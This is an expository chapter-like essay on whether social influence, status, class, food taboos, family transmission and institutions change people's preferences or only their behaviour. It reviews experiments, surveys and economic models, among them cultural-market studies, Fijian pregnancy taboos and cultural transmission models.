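We can't rerun a year to see whether its hit songs would become hits again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by running the same market several times. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly young Americans. Visitors picked songs from a menu, rated each one from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

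The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. Each of the others joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the second time, they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

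The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when a single song out of many takes them all. With two songs, a split of 75% to 25% scores 0.25. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's share between each pair of worlds, then averaged over all pairs and all songs. For the independent group, they compared random halves. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

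| | Inequality | Unpredictability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, independent | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 1, counts shown | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 2, independent | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Experiment 2, counts shown | 0.51 | 1.3 |

An average song gets about 2.1% of downloads, so a typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large. The best songs, judged by their downloads in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

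### More downloads without more liking

A song's downloads depend on how many people try it and what share of them then download it. Salganik and colleagues found that songs with higher average ratings were also downloaded by a larger share of their listeners (a correlation of 0.87), so a download after listening is a reasonable sign of liking. But equally liked songs can still have very different totals. If 200 people try one song and 50 try another, and 40% of listeners download each, the first gets 80 downloads and the second gets 20.

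Krumme and colleagues concluded that popularity affected only which songs people tried. In their model, the chance that someone tries a song depends on the appeal of its title, its place on the screen and its download count, but the chance that they then download it is the same as in the independent group. Their simulation of the second experiment gave an inequality of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 1.2 points, close to the real values of 0.51 and 1.3. They tuned the strength of the social signal to produce this match, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. But the raw totals also support their conclusion, since people in the second experiment downloaded 40% of the songs they tried when they could see the download counts and 39% when they couldn't.

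That total could hide opposite changes for different songs. Lynn, Walker and Peterson (2016), in *Is Popular More Likeable?*, found that popularity raised people's likeability ratings only for lower-quality songs. This is weak evidence that liking itself changed, because someone unsure how to rate a mediocre song may use its popularity as a hint, and an immediate rating doesn't show whether she will still enjoy the song next week.

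### False popularity and its correction

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. They let people download songs from a market of 48, then inverted its popularity rankings so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The whole experiment had 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because they saw worse songs ranked higher.

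Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that markets where people can see others' choices usually correct themselves. He calls an option inferior if most people reject it when they don't know what others chose. An inferior option can stay on top only if the chance that the next person picks it is at least as high as the share of earlier people who did.

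Suppose 40% of people would pick option A without any social information, and the share of each new group that picks A is halfway between 40% and the previous group's share. If 90% of one group picked A, 65% of the next group will, then 52.5%, then about 46%. As with the fading habit, differences shrink over time. A would remain the most popular option only if people followed the crowd much more closely, as in the reinforcing habit.

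Van de Rijt reanalysed the 2006 data by comparing each world's ranking of the songs with the independent group's. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second half. The correction was almost complete, since samples of the same size from the independent group reached only 0.79. In the second experiment, which sorted the list by popularity, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, and it fell in one of the eight worlds. Van de Rijt describes both experiments as close to full correction, which seems to overstate the second result.

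He then ran a new experiment with 5,068 people and seven choices between pairs of things such as wallpapers, artworks and pieces of music. Some people saw false counts in which the inferior option had about 93% of the earlier votes. The first 100 people to see these counts picked that option about half the time, while people who saw no counts picked it 31% to 41% of the time. The effect faded as real choices diluted the false ones, and the better option ended up ahead in all seven cases.

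In another version, people could choose only between options that two earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the program recorded that choice automatically. The inferior option stayed the most popular in two of the seven cases. Van de Rijt concludes that when inferior things stay popular, it is usually because people can't easily reach the alternatives.

These experiments do not show whether anyone's taste changed. Each person took part only once, whereas in real life the same people choose repeatedly. Later choices in the experiments came from newcomers whose tastes the earlier rankings had not affected, so the market would have corrected itself even if popularity had permanently changed what the early visitors liked.

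### Children who eat together

Research on children's food comes closer, because it sometimes measures liking after the peers have gone. In 1980 Leann Birch asked 39 preschool children to rank nine vegetables. She then sat each of 17 target children at lunch with three or four others who had the opposite preference between two of the vegetables, and let the children choose either one. On the first day the target children mostly chose their own favourite, but by the fourth day they had shifted to the one their companions liked.

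Birch also reassessed the children's preferences without their companions present. Ward, Bélanger and colleagues (2016) report in *Relationship between eating behaviors and physical activity of preschoolers and their peers* that 12 of the 17 target children ranked their less-liked vegetable higher than before, with a median rise of 2.5 places. Fewer than half of their companions ranked their own less-liked vegetable higher.

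Comparing the target children in Birch's study with their companions helps rule out chance as the explanation, because a vegetable that a child ranks low one day will tend to rise the next time in both groups. The comparison doesn't rule out mere exposure, because the target children ate more of the vegetable they had liked less and their companions did not. The companions may therefore have changed the target children's taste for the vegetable only by getting them to eat it. A researcher could test this by having other children eat the same vegetable just as often, but alone.

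Other studies provide stronger evidence of imitation than of lasting liking. In 1938 Karl Duncker had English nursery children choose between foods after watching a child with opposite preferences do so. They matched that child's choice 81% of the time, compared with 26% in a control condition, and copied older children more than younger ones. In a 2009 Welsh trial of 49 children, watching peers refuse a new food had a bigger effect than watching them enjoy it. Ward and colleagues judge the evidence for peer influence on young children's eating to be consistent but weak.

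The effect can also disappear. In *Effectiveness of trained peer models to encourage food acceptance in preschool children* (2002), Hendy trained some children to eat new foods enthusiastically in front of others. The other children ate more at those meals, but a month later they liked the foods no better than foods nobody had demonstrated. An adult's example may not be enough on its own either. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* describes a study in which children who saw a parent eat a disliked vegetable first came to like it more only if they also got a reward.

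Sharps and Robinson (2017), in *Perceived eating norms and children's eating behaviour*, tried to separate two reasons children might copy others' eating: to gain approval or to learn how to behave. They showed 100 children aged six to 11 a false record in which six earlier children had eaten either all their carrots or none, then left them alone with a bowl of carrots. Children who thought the others had eaten all their carrots ate more. Telling children beforehand that other children especially liked them, rather than leaving them unsure, made no significant difference. In a second study, the record had most influence when the children were eating in an unfamiliar situation. Both results suggest that the children were using the record to work out how to behave. However, the test of approval was fairly weak, since 40% of the children who were meant to feel unsure still thought they were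 especially liked.

### Ratings in a brain scanner

Someone who says she likes a face more after hearing that others do may not actually like it more. Two groups of researchers used brain imaging to find out. In 2009 Vasily Klucharev and colleagues scanned women while they rated the attractiveness of 222 faces and saw, after each rating, how other women had supposedly rated the same face. Half an hour later, the women unexpectedly had to rate the faces again, and their ratings had moved towards the group's. When the group had disagreed with them, activity had risen in a part of the frontal cortex that responds to errors and fallen in the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards. Stronger responses predicted larger changes in the ratings.

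In 2011 Jamil Zaki and colleagues scanned young men's brains while they rated faces for the second time. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that track how much people value things, depended on what the men believed their peers had thought of each face. The researchers took this as a sign that the men had privately accepted their peers' view.

This is evidence against the idea that people merely reported ratings they didn't believe. It doesn't establish that the faces gave them more pleasure, because the same brain regions respond to money, praise and agreement itself. In 2010 Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues found more activity in the ventral striatum when music reviewers agreed with a person's choice of song. Someone who expects peers to approve of their rating might show the same activity without liking the face more.

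The ratings have a problem much like the one Chen and Risen found in studies of choice. If a woman gives a face the highest score, the group can only disagree by rating it lower, and her second rating will also tend to be lower by chance. Rongjun Yu and Li Chen repeated the procedure in 2015 and found no conformity once they corrected for this, although with only 13 students they could easily have missed a modest effect. In 2014 Yi Huang and colleagues found that people's ratings still leaned towards the group's after three days, but not after seven. The experiments with faces are a fairly good test of changed liking, because they control exposure better than Birch's did and people can judge a face for themselves, but the effects found so far are small and short-lived.

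### Emulation and relative consumption

Theories of status concern influence over years rather than minutes. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen argued that people buy expensive things to display their wealth, and that each class copies the one just above it. Most of this influence works through the approval channel, and the desire for standing stays fixed. But Veblen also thought that people come to see expense as beauty. He compared a hand-wrought silver spoon costing $10 to $20 with an aluminium one that cost 10 to 20 cents and worked about as well. He said that people admire the silver spoon's beauty, but much less if they learn it is a cheap imitation. If they sincerely find costly things more beautiful, the pursuit of status has changed their taste.

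The economist James Duesenberry put the comparison with others into a utility function in 1949. In a simple version, a household's satisfaction depends on

*c* / *R*

where *c* is its own consumption and *R* is a weighted average of other people's. If one family's consumption doubles, it feels better off, but if everyone's doubles, the ratio stays the same. Duesenberry used this to explain why rich families saved a larger share of their income than poor ones, while the country as a whole did not save a larger share as it grew richer. Milton Friedman later explained the same facts without any comparison between neighbours. In any one year, he argued, the families with high incomes include many who are having an unusually good year and are saving the surplus.

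A Dutch lottery provides cleaner evidence. Each week it picks a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to people there who bought tickets. Peter Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2011 that non-entrants living next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than other non-entrants. Their neighbours' luck affected what they bought, but in Duesenberry's model their preferences are the same as before, since they always cared about *c*/*R* and only *R* has changed.

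Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, simulated demand for status goods with agents run by language models. The agents shopped in a marketplace for five simulated days. In one version they also went on first dates, where they saw what the others were wearing. They bought more goods such as Chanel handbags and Rolex watches in this version, and prices rose instead of staying flat. The same happened with invented products, so the fame of real brands can't fully explain the result. But the models learned from human writing, which often describes people dressing up for dates, and the simulation may only be reproducing that pattern, so it is more useful for suggesting ideas to test on people than as evidence about how they behave.

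### Class and taste

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that class position forms taste itself. People grow up with different amounts of money and of what he called cultural capital, the knowledge and manners that families and schools pass on. From these conditions they acquire a *habitus*, a set of lasting dispositions that makes some things feel natural to them and others pretentious or vulgar. People who have had little money come to like food that is filling and cheap, while those who have had more care more about how it is presented. Unlike Veblen's consumers, people can acquire these tastes without trying to copy or impress anyone.

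Bourdieu's main evidence was a survey of 1,217 people in France in 1963 and 1967–68. The questions covered music, painting, furniture, food and which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. Tastes differed sharply by class. Manual workers often chose Strauss's *Blue Danube* as a favourite piece, while university teachers and artists were much more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Among people with the same education, family background still made a difference, especially in areas schools don't teach, such as furniture and cooking. This suggests people were not just repeating what their teachers had told them to admire.

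The survey establishes that class and taste are correlated, but it shows less clearly why. Income explains some of the difference in food and furniture, but little of the difference in favourite composers. Skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. A child who grows up with a piano in the house learns to follow a fugue, and Stigler and Becker would say that she has the same tastes as a docker's child but more music capital. Bourdieu's cultural capital is nearly the same concept, and, as with the two listeners in the earlier example, we can't tell from a record of what people listen to which description is right.

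American surveys provided further evidence against a simple hierarchy of taste. In 1992 Richard Peterson and Albert Simkus found that people in high-status jobs liked more kinds of music than other people did, from classical music and opera to kinds that critics had long considered lowbrow. Peterson called them omnivores, and with Roger Kern he reported in 1996 that Americans with highbrow tastes had become more omnivorous over the previous decade. These findings are hard to reconcile with the theory that the upper classes distinguish themselves by despising whatever is popular.

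Class and taste are still linked, however. USC Schaeffer's *Are We All Snobs?* reports that Americans from advantaged backgrounds are still far more likely to have highbrow or omnivorous tastes, and those from disadvantaged backgrounds to have lowbrow tastes. Bethany Bryson found in 1996 that even the most broad-minded listeners rejected some genres, such as heavy metal and rap, and that these tended to be the ones whose fans had the least education. Broad taste may itself have become a mark of status. Surveys are a poor way to tell whether people enjoy all the music they say they like, since it is easy to tick another genre on a form. Records of what they play when they are alone would be more convincing.

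## Food taboos

What people do in private matters even more for food taboos than for music, because groups often punish members who eat forbidden foods. If someone keeps to a taboo in private, and the food would do her no harm, the taboo may seem to have changed what she likes.

A food taboo is a prohibition that people learn from their group and expect other people, or supernatural powers, to enforce. Henrich and Henrich (2010) define taboos similarly in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*. A taboo differs from a dislike, since a woman who dislikes liver doesn't mind if her neighbour eats it. Disgust, a revulsion at the thought of eating something, is stronger than dislike but can be just as personal. Medical advice comes with a reason, and ignoring it is unwise, but breaking a taboo is considered wrong.

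Food aversions and taboos can coexist. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, many women find the smell of fish disgusting in early pregnancy, and taboos also forbid pregnant women from eating certain fish. McKerracher, Collard and Henrich (2016), in *Food Aversions and Cravings during Pregnancy on Yasawa Island, Fiji*, found that women were mainly averse to foods likely to make pregnancy harder. But Henrich and Henrich found no connection between the foods that disgusted women in the first three months of pregnancy and the taboo foods.

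### How advice becomes a prohibition

People may first avoid a food because it is harmful, and this can turn into a norm against eating it. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) had people read about imaginary creatures called Glerks. In one version, purple berries were poisonous to Glerks. Each reader wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next "generation" of readers saw only one of these summaries. The researchers ran five such scenarios through four generations, with 90 people in each generation.

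As the message passed along, people increasingly dropped the reason and wrote only "don't eat the purple berries". Readers tended to take a bare instruction as a rule. On a six-point scale, average agreement that eating the berries was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who read only the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks, the imaginary creatures in the text, were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82, although the original text mentioned neither a rule nor a punishment. Readers were guessing about the customs of these creatures, so the experiment shows how people can come to believe that a rule exists, but not how they lose the desire for a food.

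Dislike of a food can also become a taboo. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* connects this kind of change with the mere-exposure effect. If people feel comfortable around familiar behaviour and uneasy around unfamiliar behaviour, they will be colder towards someone who eats strange food, and they can end up punishing departures from a shared habit without anyone deciding to do so. It is also plausible that taboos create dislike, since a child who sees adults recoil from pork may learn to find it disgusting.

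### Poisonous fish in Fiji

Some taboos protect health. Large reef fish around Yasawa can carry ciguatera toxins, which harm fetuses and pass into breast milk. Of 60 randomly chosen adults in three villages, 58% had suffered fish poisoning, typically with about a week of acute symptoms and a month of lingering ones.

Henrich and Henrich asked women about 17 foods. More than 87% said that moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic, were taboo in pregnancy. Fewer than 5% said the same of staples such as yams and cassava. The researchers also took reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared how often the same women had been poisoned at different times of life.

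| Period of a woman's adult life | Average poisonings per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | – |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

The figure for the last 28 weeks is a fairer measure of the taboo than the one for the whole pregnancy, because sickness puts many women off all fish in the first three months.

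Almost every woman kept the main taboos, so Henrich and Henrich could not compare women who kept them with those who didn't. They acknowledge that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding may have reduced poisoning. But breastfeeding women reported craving fish and needed more food than usual, which should have exposed them to more toxins. The taboos probably caused at least part of the reduction.

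Fewer than 5% of women said they had learned any of their taboos from direct experience. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, almost a third from other elders, and almost a quarter from "wise women" whom villagers respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Henrich and Henrich argue that copying such women corrects the errors that would build up if daughters learned only from their families. A rule can then stay useful for generations even if the people who follow it don't know why it works.

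However, the Fijian taboos are weak evidence of changed tastes. Villagers on Yasawa prize turtle and moray eel and regularly eat them when the taboos do not apply. A woman who gives up eel while pregnant and enjoys it again afterwards has liked it throughout.

### Meat, pigs and animals that don't fit

Many taboos have no such obvious benefit. In 2003 Daniel Fessler and David Navarrete compared taboos in 78 cultures and found that meat, though people prize it, was the most common target. They argued that meat readily provokes disgust because it can carry dangerous parasites and germs. People who feel disgust when they see others eat something may come to treat eating it as wrong. The Fijian data partly fit this argument. Apart from spices, the most avoided foods were all animals, and about a fifth of women named the meat of land animals. All of them meant pigs, and only one also mentioned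 cows. Disgust at meat in general cannot explain why people single out pigs.

The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that food taboos had practical reasons. Pigs suited the ancient Middle East badly because they need shade and water, eat food that people could eat, and give no milk, wool or labour. Indian farmers needed cattle to pull ploughs and supply milk and dung, so a family that ate its cattle in a drought could not farm when the rain returned. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in 1966 that the biblical food rules were about order. Proper livestock had cloven hooves and chewed the cud, so the pig, which has cloven hooves but does not chew the cud, was unclean.

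Harris has to explain why people needed a ban on pigs if raising them was already a bad investment. He replied that pork was tempting enough for some people to raise pigs anyway, which harmed everyone else. He also objected that priests may have chosen cud-chewing as a test because it excluded the pig, which would make Douglas's explanation circular. Her account is better than his at explaining bans on animals that nobody farms.

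Henrich and Henrich tested a version of Douglas's idea by asking 140 Fijian adults to classify sea creatures. Octopus and squid were ambiguous, since 44% of people called them fish and 39% called them another kind of animal, and a minority of women treated octopus as taboo. But over 90% of people classified shark, rock cod and moray eel as fish, and almost all women avoided these in pregnancy. Ambiguity may help explain some of the weaker taboos on Yasawa, but not the strongest ones.

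Taboos can also spread to similar foods. Freshwater eels are harmless, but villagers consider them similar to moray eels, and some women avoided both. These women also agreed less with the consensus about other foods (87% versus 93%), which suggests that they had been taught less clearly and inferred the rest by analogy.

### Taboos as markers

An arbitrary taboo may be useful because it shows who belongs to a group. Richard McElreath, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a model of this in 2003. In the model, people do better when they deal with others who share their norms, and they copy whoever is successful.

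Suppose two customs for sharing work are equally common in a valley, and partners succeed only if both follow the same one. People who pair up at random succeed half the time. Now suppose 80% of those who avoid pork follow the first custom and 80% of those who eat it follow the second. If people choose partners with the same diet, they succeed 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Pork avoiders who follow the first custom succeed 80% of the time and those who follow the second only 20%, so the latter will copy the first custom, and diet will predict people's customs even more accurately.

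The model explains why an arbitrary difference can last once it exists, but it applies equally to other markers, such as a distinctive hat. Food may have an advantage as a marker because people who can't share a meal find it harder to mix.

### Religious identity and diet in India

If taboos express membership of a group, people should follow them more closely when membership matters more to them. Atkin, Colson-Sihra and Shayo (2021), in *How Do We Choose Our Identity?*, tested this with food surveys covering about 350,000 Indian households between 1987 and 2000. They focused on the taboos against beef for Hindus, pork and alcohol for Muslims, and alcohol and all meat for upper-caste Hindus.

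In their model, each household belongs to a religious and an ethnic group and identifies with whichever gives it more utility. A simple version is

*U*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *d*(*x*, *x*ⱼ) + *y*ⱼ + *κ*ⱼ

where *f*(*x*) is what the household gets from its diet *x*, *d* is the distance between that diet and the typical diet *x*ⱼ of group *j*, *y*ⱼ is the group's status, and *κ*ⱼ measures how much membership is on people's minds.

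One surprising prediction is that a higher price for one forbidden food can make people give up another. Suppose a Muslim man gets 30 rupees' worth of enjoyment a week from pork and 40 from alcohol, after subtracting what he pays for them. Being a good Muslim would be worth 60 to him, but he would have to give up both and lose 70, so he keeps consuming them. If pork becomes more expensive and its net enjoyment falls to 10, he would lose only 50 by giving up both. He therefore gives up both, even though the price of alcohol hasn't changed.

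Atkin and colleagues found that a 10% rise in the price of other taboo goods increased abstention from a taboo good by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, relative to its effect on non-taboo goods. The lowest figure comes from the strictest comparison and is only marginally significant, so the effect may be very small.

Conflict had a clearer effect. Hindu–Muslim violence in a district during the same quarter or the previous two quarters raised adherence to taboos by about 6 percentage points relative to other goods. Two findings count against shortages, or fear of visiting a butcher of the other religion, as the cause. The effect was not significantly weaker where more butchers were neither Hindu nor Muslim, and in the raw data Muslims ate more beef and lower-caste Hindus ate more pork around the time of a conflict. Atkin and colleagues accept that they cannot entirely rule out that changes in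 identity led to the violence.

The effect of a conflict faded after about nine months, so prices and group status did more to change identities over the period. By Bowles's test, a shift this brief looks more like a response to circumstances than an internalised preference. The more stable part of the pattern could be internalised. Upper-caste Hindus, for example, reported almost no beef consumption at any time.

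### A forbidden berry that does no harm

A computer simulation suggests another use for pointless taboos. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated world in which eight agents at a time gathered berries. Each agent learned by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. A berry was worth four points, but one kind was poisonous and, after a delay, cut the value of later berries to one point.

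In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, who could then punish it. The offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20 points. In other populations, both the poisonous berry and a harmless one were taboo.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal. They did learn with one taboo, and learned faster when a second, pointless taboo was added. For a time midway through training, groups with the pointless taboo also earned more in total, even after losses from punishment. The extra offences gave agents more practice at punishing, a skill that applies to any rule, whereas agents have to learn separately which berries to avoid.

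Köster and colleagues fixed both the taboos and the reward for punishing in advance, so the simulation doesn't show why either would arise in human societies. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues addressed part of this problem with agents that observe punishments to learn what their group disapproves of. Two members of the original team have since moved away from fixed rewards. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object that such models depend heavily on numbers the modeller has to choose, and propose a theory in which tastes emerge from experience and culture.

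### Do taboos enter people's tastes?

Critics of fixed utility argue that food taboos must have become part of people's tastes. They reason that the forbidden food is harmless and that people avoid it even when nobody can see them, so neither danger nor punishment explains the avoidance.

The first premise is false for the Fijian fish but true for many other foods. But the argument depends on what the eater believes. Someone who thinks that a harmless fish will injure her baby can avoid it without any change in her tastes. Even someone who doubts the rule may follow it out of caution, because people often can't tell which inherited rules protect them. If she loses little by giving up a fish and sees even a small chance of serious harm from eating it, keeping the taboo is sensible.

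The second premise is hard to establish. Household surveys record what people tell an interviewer, who is also an observer. Even a small risk of discovery may deter someone. If a man values a meal at £5 but thinks eating it carries a 1% chance of losing relationships he values at £10,000, his expected loss is £100. A believer may also think that God sees every meal.

The Indian study provides some evidence that fear of other people is not the whole explanation. The effect of conflict did not shrink when Atkin and colleagues left out households that had served meals to guests. Their estimates of changing identity also matched changes in votes for religious and ethnic parties, which are harder to observe than meals. However, the researchers say they cannot clearly separate the psychological benefits of following a group's customs from the material ones.

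When Köster and colleagues placed trained agents alone in an empty room with a berry that was forbidden but harmless, the agents still tended to avoid it. Nobody was there to punish them, and the berry was worth four points, as it always had been. The agents' rewards had not changed, but they had learned a habit in a world where eating the berry led to punishment. They could not learn during this test. If they could have, they might have discovered that the berry was now safe and gone back to eating it.

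A defender of fixed utility can also say that people value being a good Muslim or a good Hindu, and that eating the taboo food in private would spoil this. As in self-signalling, the person is her own observer. This reply fits the Indian evidence on prices and conflict well, but it makes fixed utility much harder to refute. Atkin and colleagues describe identifying with a group as having different preferences, but in their model people choose between identities by one unchanging rule. The same behaviour fits both a fixed ranking of identities and a changing ranking of foods, as with the two descriptions of the music lover.

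The explanations do make different predictions about someone who would otherwise enjoy the food:

| Why she avoids it | If nobody could find out | If she became certain it was safe | If she left the group and its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of other people's sanctions | Eats it | Still avoids it | Eats it |
| Caution about harm | Still avoids it | Eats it | Avoids it until she learns it is safe |
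| Identity | Still avoids it | Still avoids it | Eats it |
| Changed taste | Still avoids it | Still avoids it | Still avoids it |

The best evidence would come from people who have left a religion that forbids pork, no longer fear its sanctions and know that pork is safe. If they still find pork repulsive after trying it several times, a changed taste is the best explanation, since repeated tasting should have weakened a mere habit. Researchers would also need to compare them with people who grew up without pork for other reasons, because some of the former believers' reluctance may come from not having eaten pork while growing up.

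## How families, markets and political systems shape preferences

People whose parents avoid pork often raise their own children without it. Families also pass on religions, political views and attitudes to work, but children learn from teachers, friends and neighbours too, so a family's trait can spread or die out. Bisin and Verdier (2001) built an influential economic model of this process in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*.

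### Passing on a trait

In the model, every adult has one of two traits, *a* or *b*, such as two religions or two degrees of patience. Each parent has one child, who starts with neither trait. A share *q* of parents have trait *a*. Each of them passes it on with probability *τ*ᵃ, while each parent with trait *b* passes it on with probability *τ*ᵇ. (The superscripts are labels, not powers.) When a parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random, who has trait *a* with probability *q*.

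The child of an *a* parent therefore ends up with trait *a* with probability *τ*ᵃ + (1 − *τ*ᵃ)*q*, and the child of a *b* parent with probability (1 − *τ*ᵇ)*q*. Weighting these by the two groups' shares and adding them gives the share in the next generation:

*q*′ = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*τ*ᵃ − *τ*ᵇ)

Suppose that 20 of 100 families have trait *a*, each family has one child, and parents pass on their own trait with probability 0.4 in the minority and 0.1 in the majority. On average, eight minority children take their parents' trait, and 2.4 of the other 12 pick up trait *a* by copying someone else. Eight majority children also take their parents' trait, but 14.4 of the other 72 pick up trait *a*. In total, 24.8 children have trait *a*, so its share of the population, *q*, rises from 0.2 to 0.248.

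One generation doesn't show where the process ends. If the two probabilities never changed, trait *a* would eventually take over completely. Bisin and Verdier instead let parents choose how hard to try. They assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences, which they call imperfect empathy, so every parent wants a child with the parent's own trait. If having such a child is worth *V*, and succeeding with probability *τ* costs *τ*²/2, an *a* parent chooses

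*τ*ᵃ = (1 − *q*)*V*

because the effort matters only when the child would otherwise have copied someone with trait *b*. With *V* at 0.5 for everyone, this gives the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 in the example. As the minority grows, its parents relax and the majority's parents try harder, until the population settles at half and half. A trait can survive this way even if it makes people poorer.

In a second version, which Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent's effort works only if the child also meets a like-minded adult outside the family. If both groups care equally, all parents try equally hard, but majority parents succeed more often because their children meet more people like them. If the majority succeeds with probability 0.4 and the minority with 0.1, the minority's share falls from 0.2 to 0.152, and its children then meet even fewer like-minded adults.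 The table shows both versions from two starting points, with *V* set to 3.125 in the second version to match these probabilities.

| Generation | Minorities succeed more, from 20% | Minorities succeed more, from 80% | Majorities succeed more, from 20% | Majorities succeed more, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 93.9 |
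| Long run | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The first version behaves like the fading habit, but over generations instead of periods. The second behaves like the reinforcing habit, so the trait that starts out more common prevails.

Later models make diversity less certain. Bisin and Verdier (2026), in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, let *V* depend on how common a trait is. Parents may care more about passing on a language, for example, if their children will meet many people who speak it. This pushes towards uniformity, and the outcome depends on whether minority parents' extra effort offsets it. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, describe a model by Jiabin Wu and Hanzhe Zhang with left-wing, right-wing and centrist families. If parents at each extreme object to the other extreme at least twice as strongly as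 to the centre, they try so much harder than centrist parents to pass on their views that the centre eventually disappears.

### Do minorities try harder?

American Jews seem to celebrate Hanukkah partly in response to Christmas. In *Is Hanukkah Responsive to Christmas?*, Abramitzky, Einav and Rigbi (2010) found that Jews with young children were more likely to celebrate Hanukkah, and that Jewish spending on the holiday was higher in counties where Jews made up a smaller share of the population. In an earlier version of the paper, Abramitzky, Einav and Rigbi (2008) found that having children did not have the same effect on whether Jews celebrated other Jewish holidays. If these parents were just more religious, they should have celebrated the other holidays more too, so competition with Christmas is a better explanation.

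In a handbook survey, Bisin and Verdier report Danny Cohen-Zada's figures on Catholic schools in US counties. Catholic schools had 4.7% of all pupils in counties where Catholics made up 20 to 30% of the population, and 6.9% where they made up 70 to 80%. If all these pupils were Catholic, the schools enrolled roughly 19% of Catholic children in the first group of counties but only 9% in the second. Catholic parents apparently felt less need for separate schools where most neighbours shared their religion. In a study of Egypt also in the survey, Soiliou Namoro and Rania Roushdy estimated that families did less to pass on a preference for many or few children where that preference was already common.

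Other studies find the reverse. Patacchini and Zenou (2016), in *Social Networks and Parental Behavior in the Intergenerational Transmission of Religion*, report that American parents' investment in passing on religious values and the religiousness of their children's friends are complements: each makes the other more worthwhile. *Cultural Transmission and Socialization Spillovers in Education* estimates that when children spend more time with children from similar families, highly educated parents put more effort into their children's education, while less educated parents put in less.

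Parents can also choose whom their children meet, which makes these results hard to interpret. An earlier British study by Eleonora Patacchini and Yves Zenou found that parents took more interest in their children's schooling in better-educated neighbourhoods. This may be because neighbours make parents' efforts more effective, or because keen parents moved there for the neighbours as part of their effort. Parents may also misjudge how common their trait is. Della Lena and Panebianco (2019), in *Cultural Transmission with Incomplete Information*, show that such parents may try harder to pass the trait on when their group is actually larger, even though they would try less if they believed it was larger.

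Religion in the United States shows how much families matter, and also why the model's long-run predictions are unreliable. In surveys from 1972 to 1996, about 92% of children with two Protestant parents were Protestant, and 93% of children with two Jewish parents were Jewish. When one parent was Protestant and the other Catholic, 51% of the children were Protestant and 31% Catholic. Bisin, Giorgio Topa and Verdier fitted a version of the model to these data. They found that small minorities passed on their religion far more often than would be expected by chance, but parents' efforts to do so did not fall steadily as their group grew. In their simulations, a state's population became either about 90% Protestant or entirely Jewish, depending on its initial mix of religions. They warned against treating these results as forecasts. The simulations assume, implausibly, that parents' motives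 stay constant for dozens of generations.

The evidence suggests that small religious minorities often try harder to pass their religion on to their children, but there is no general rule for all traits. Most of this evidence measures what parents do or which religion a child reports, which does not show whether the child has internalised her parents' preference. She may go to church only because they insist. By Bowles's test, she has internalised the preference only if it still guides her after she leaves home.

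### Bowles's five effects of institutions

Parents raise children within economies and political systems that also influence what people want. Bowles lists five ways economic institutions might do this.

An institution can frame a choice, changing how people see the same options. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play the same cooperation game under one of two names. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", but only about a third did in the "Wall Street Game". The researchers assigned the names at random, so the difference came from how the students read the situation, and their preferences need not have changed.

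Institutions can also affect intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Bowles suggests that people want to feel competent and in control of what they do, and that market rewards may interfere with this, much as expecting a prize made some children less interested in drawing later.

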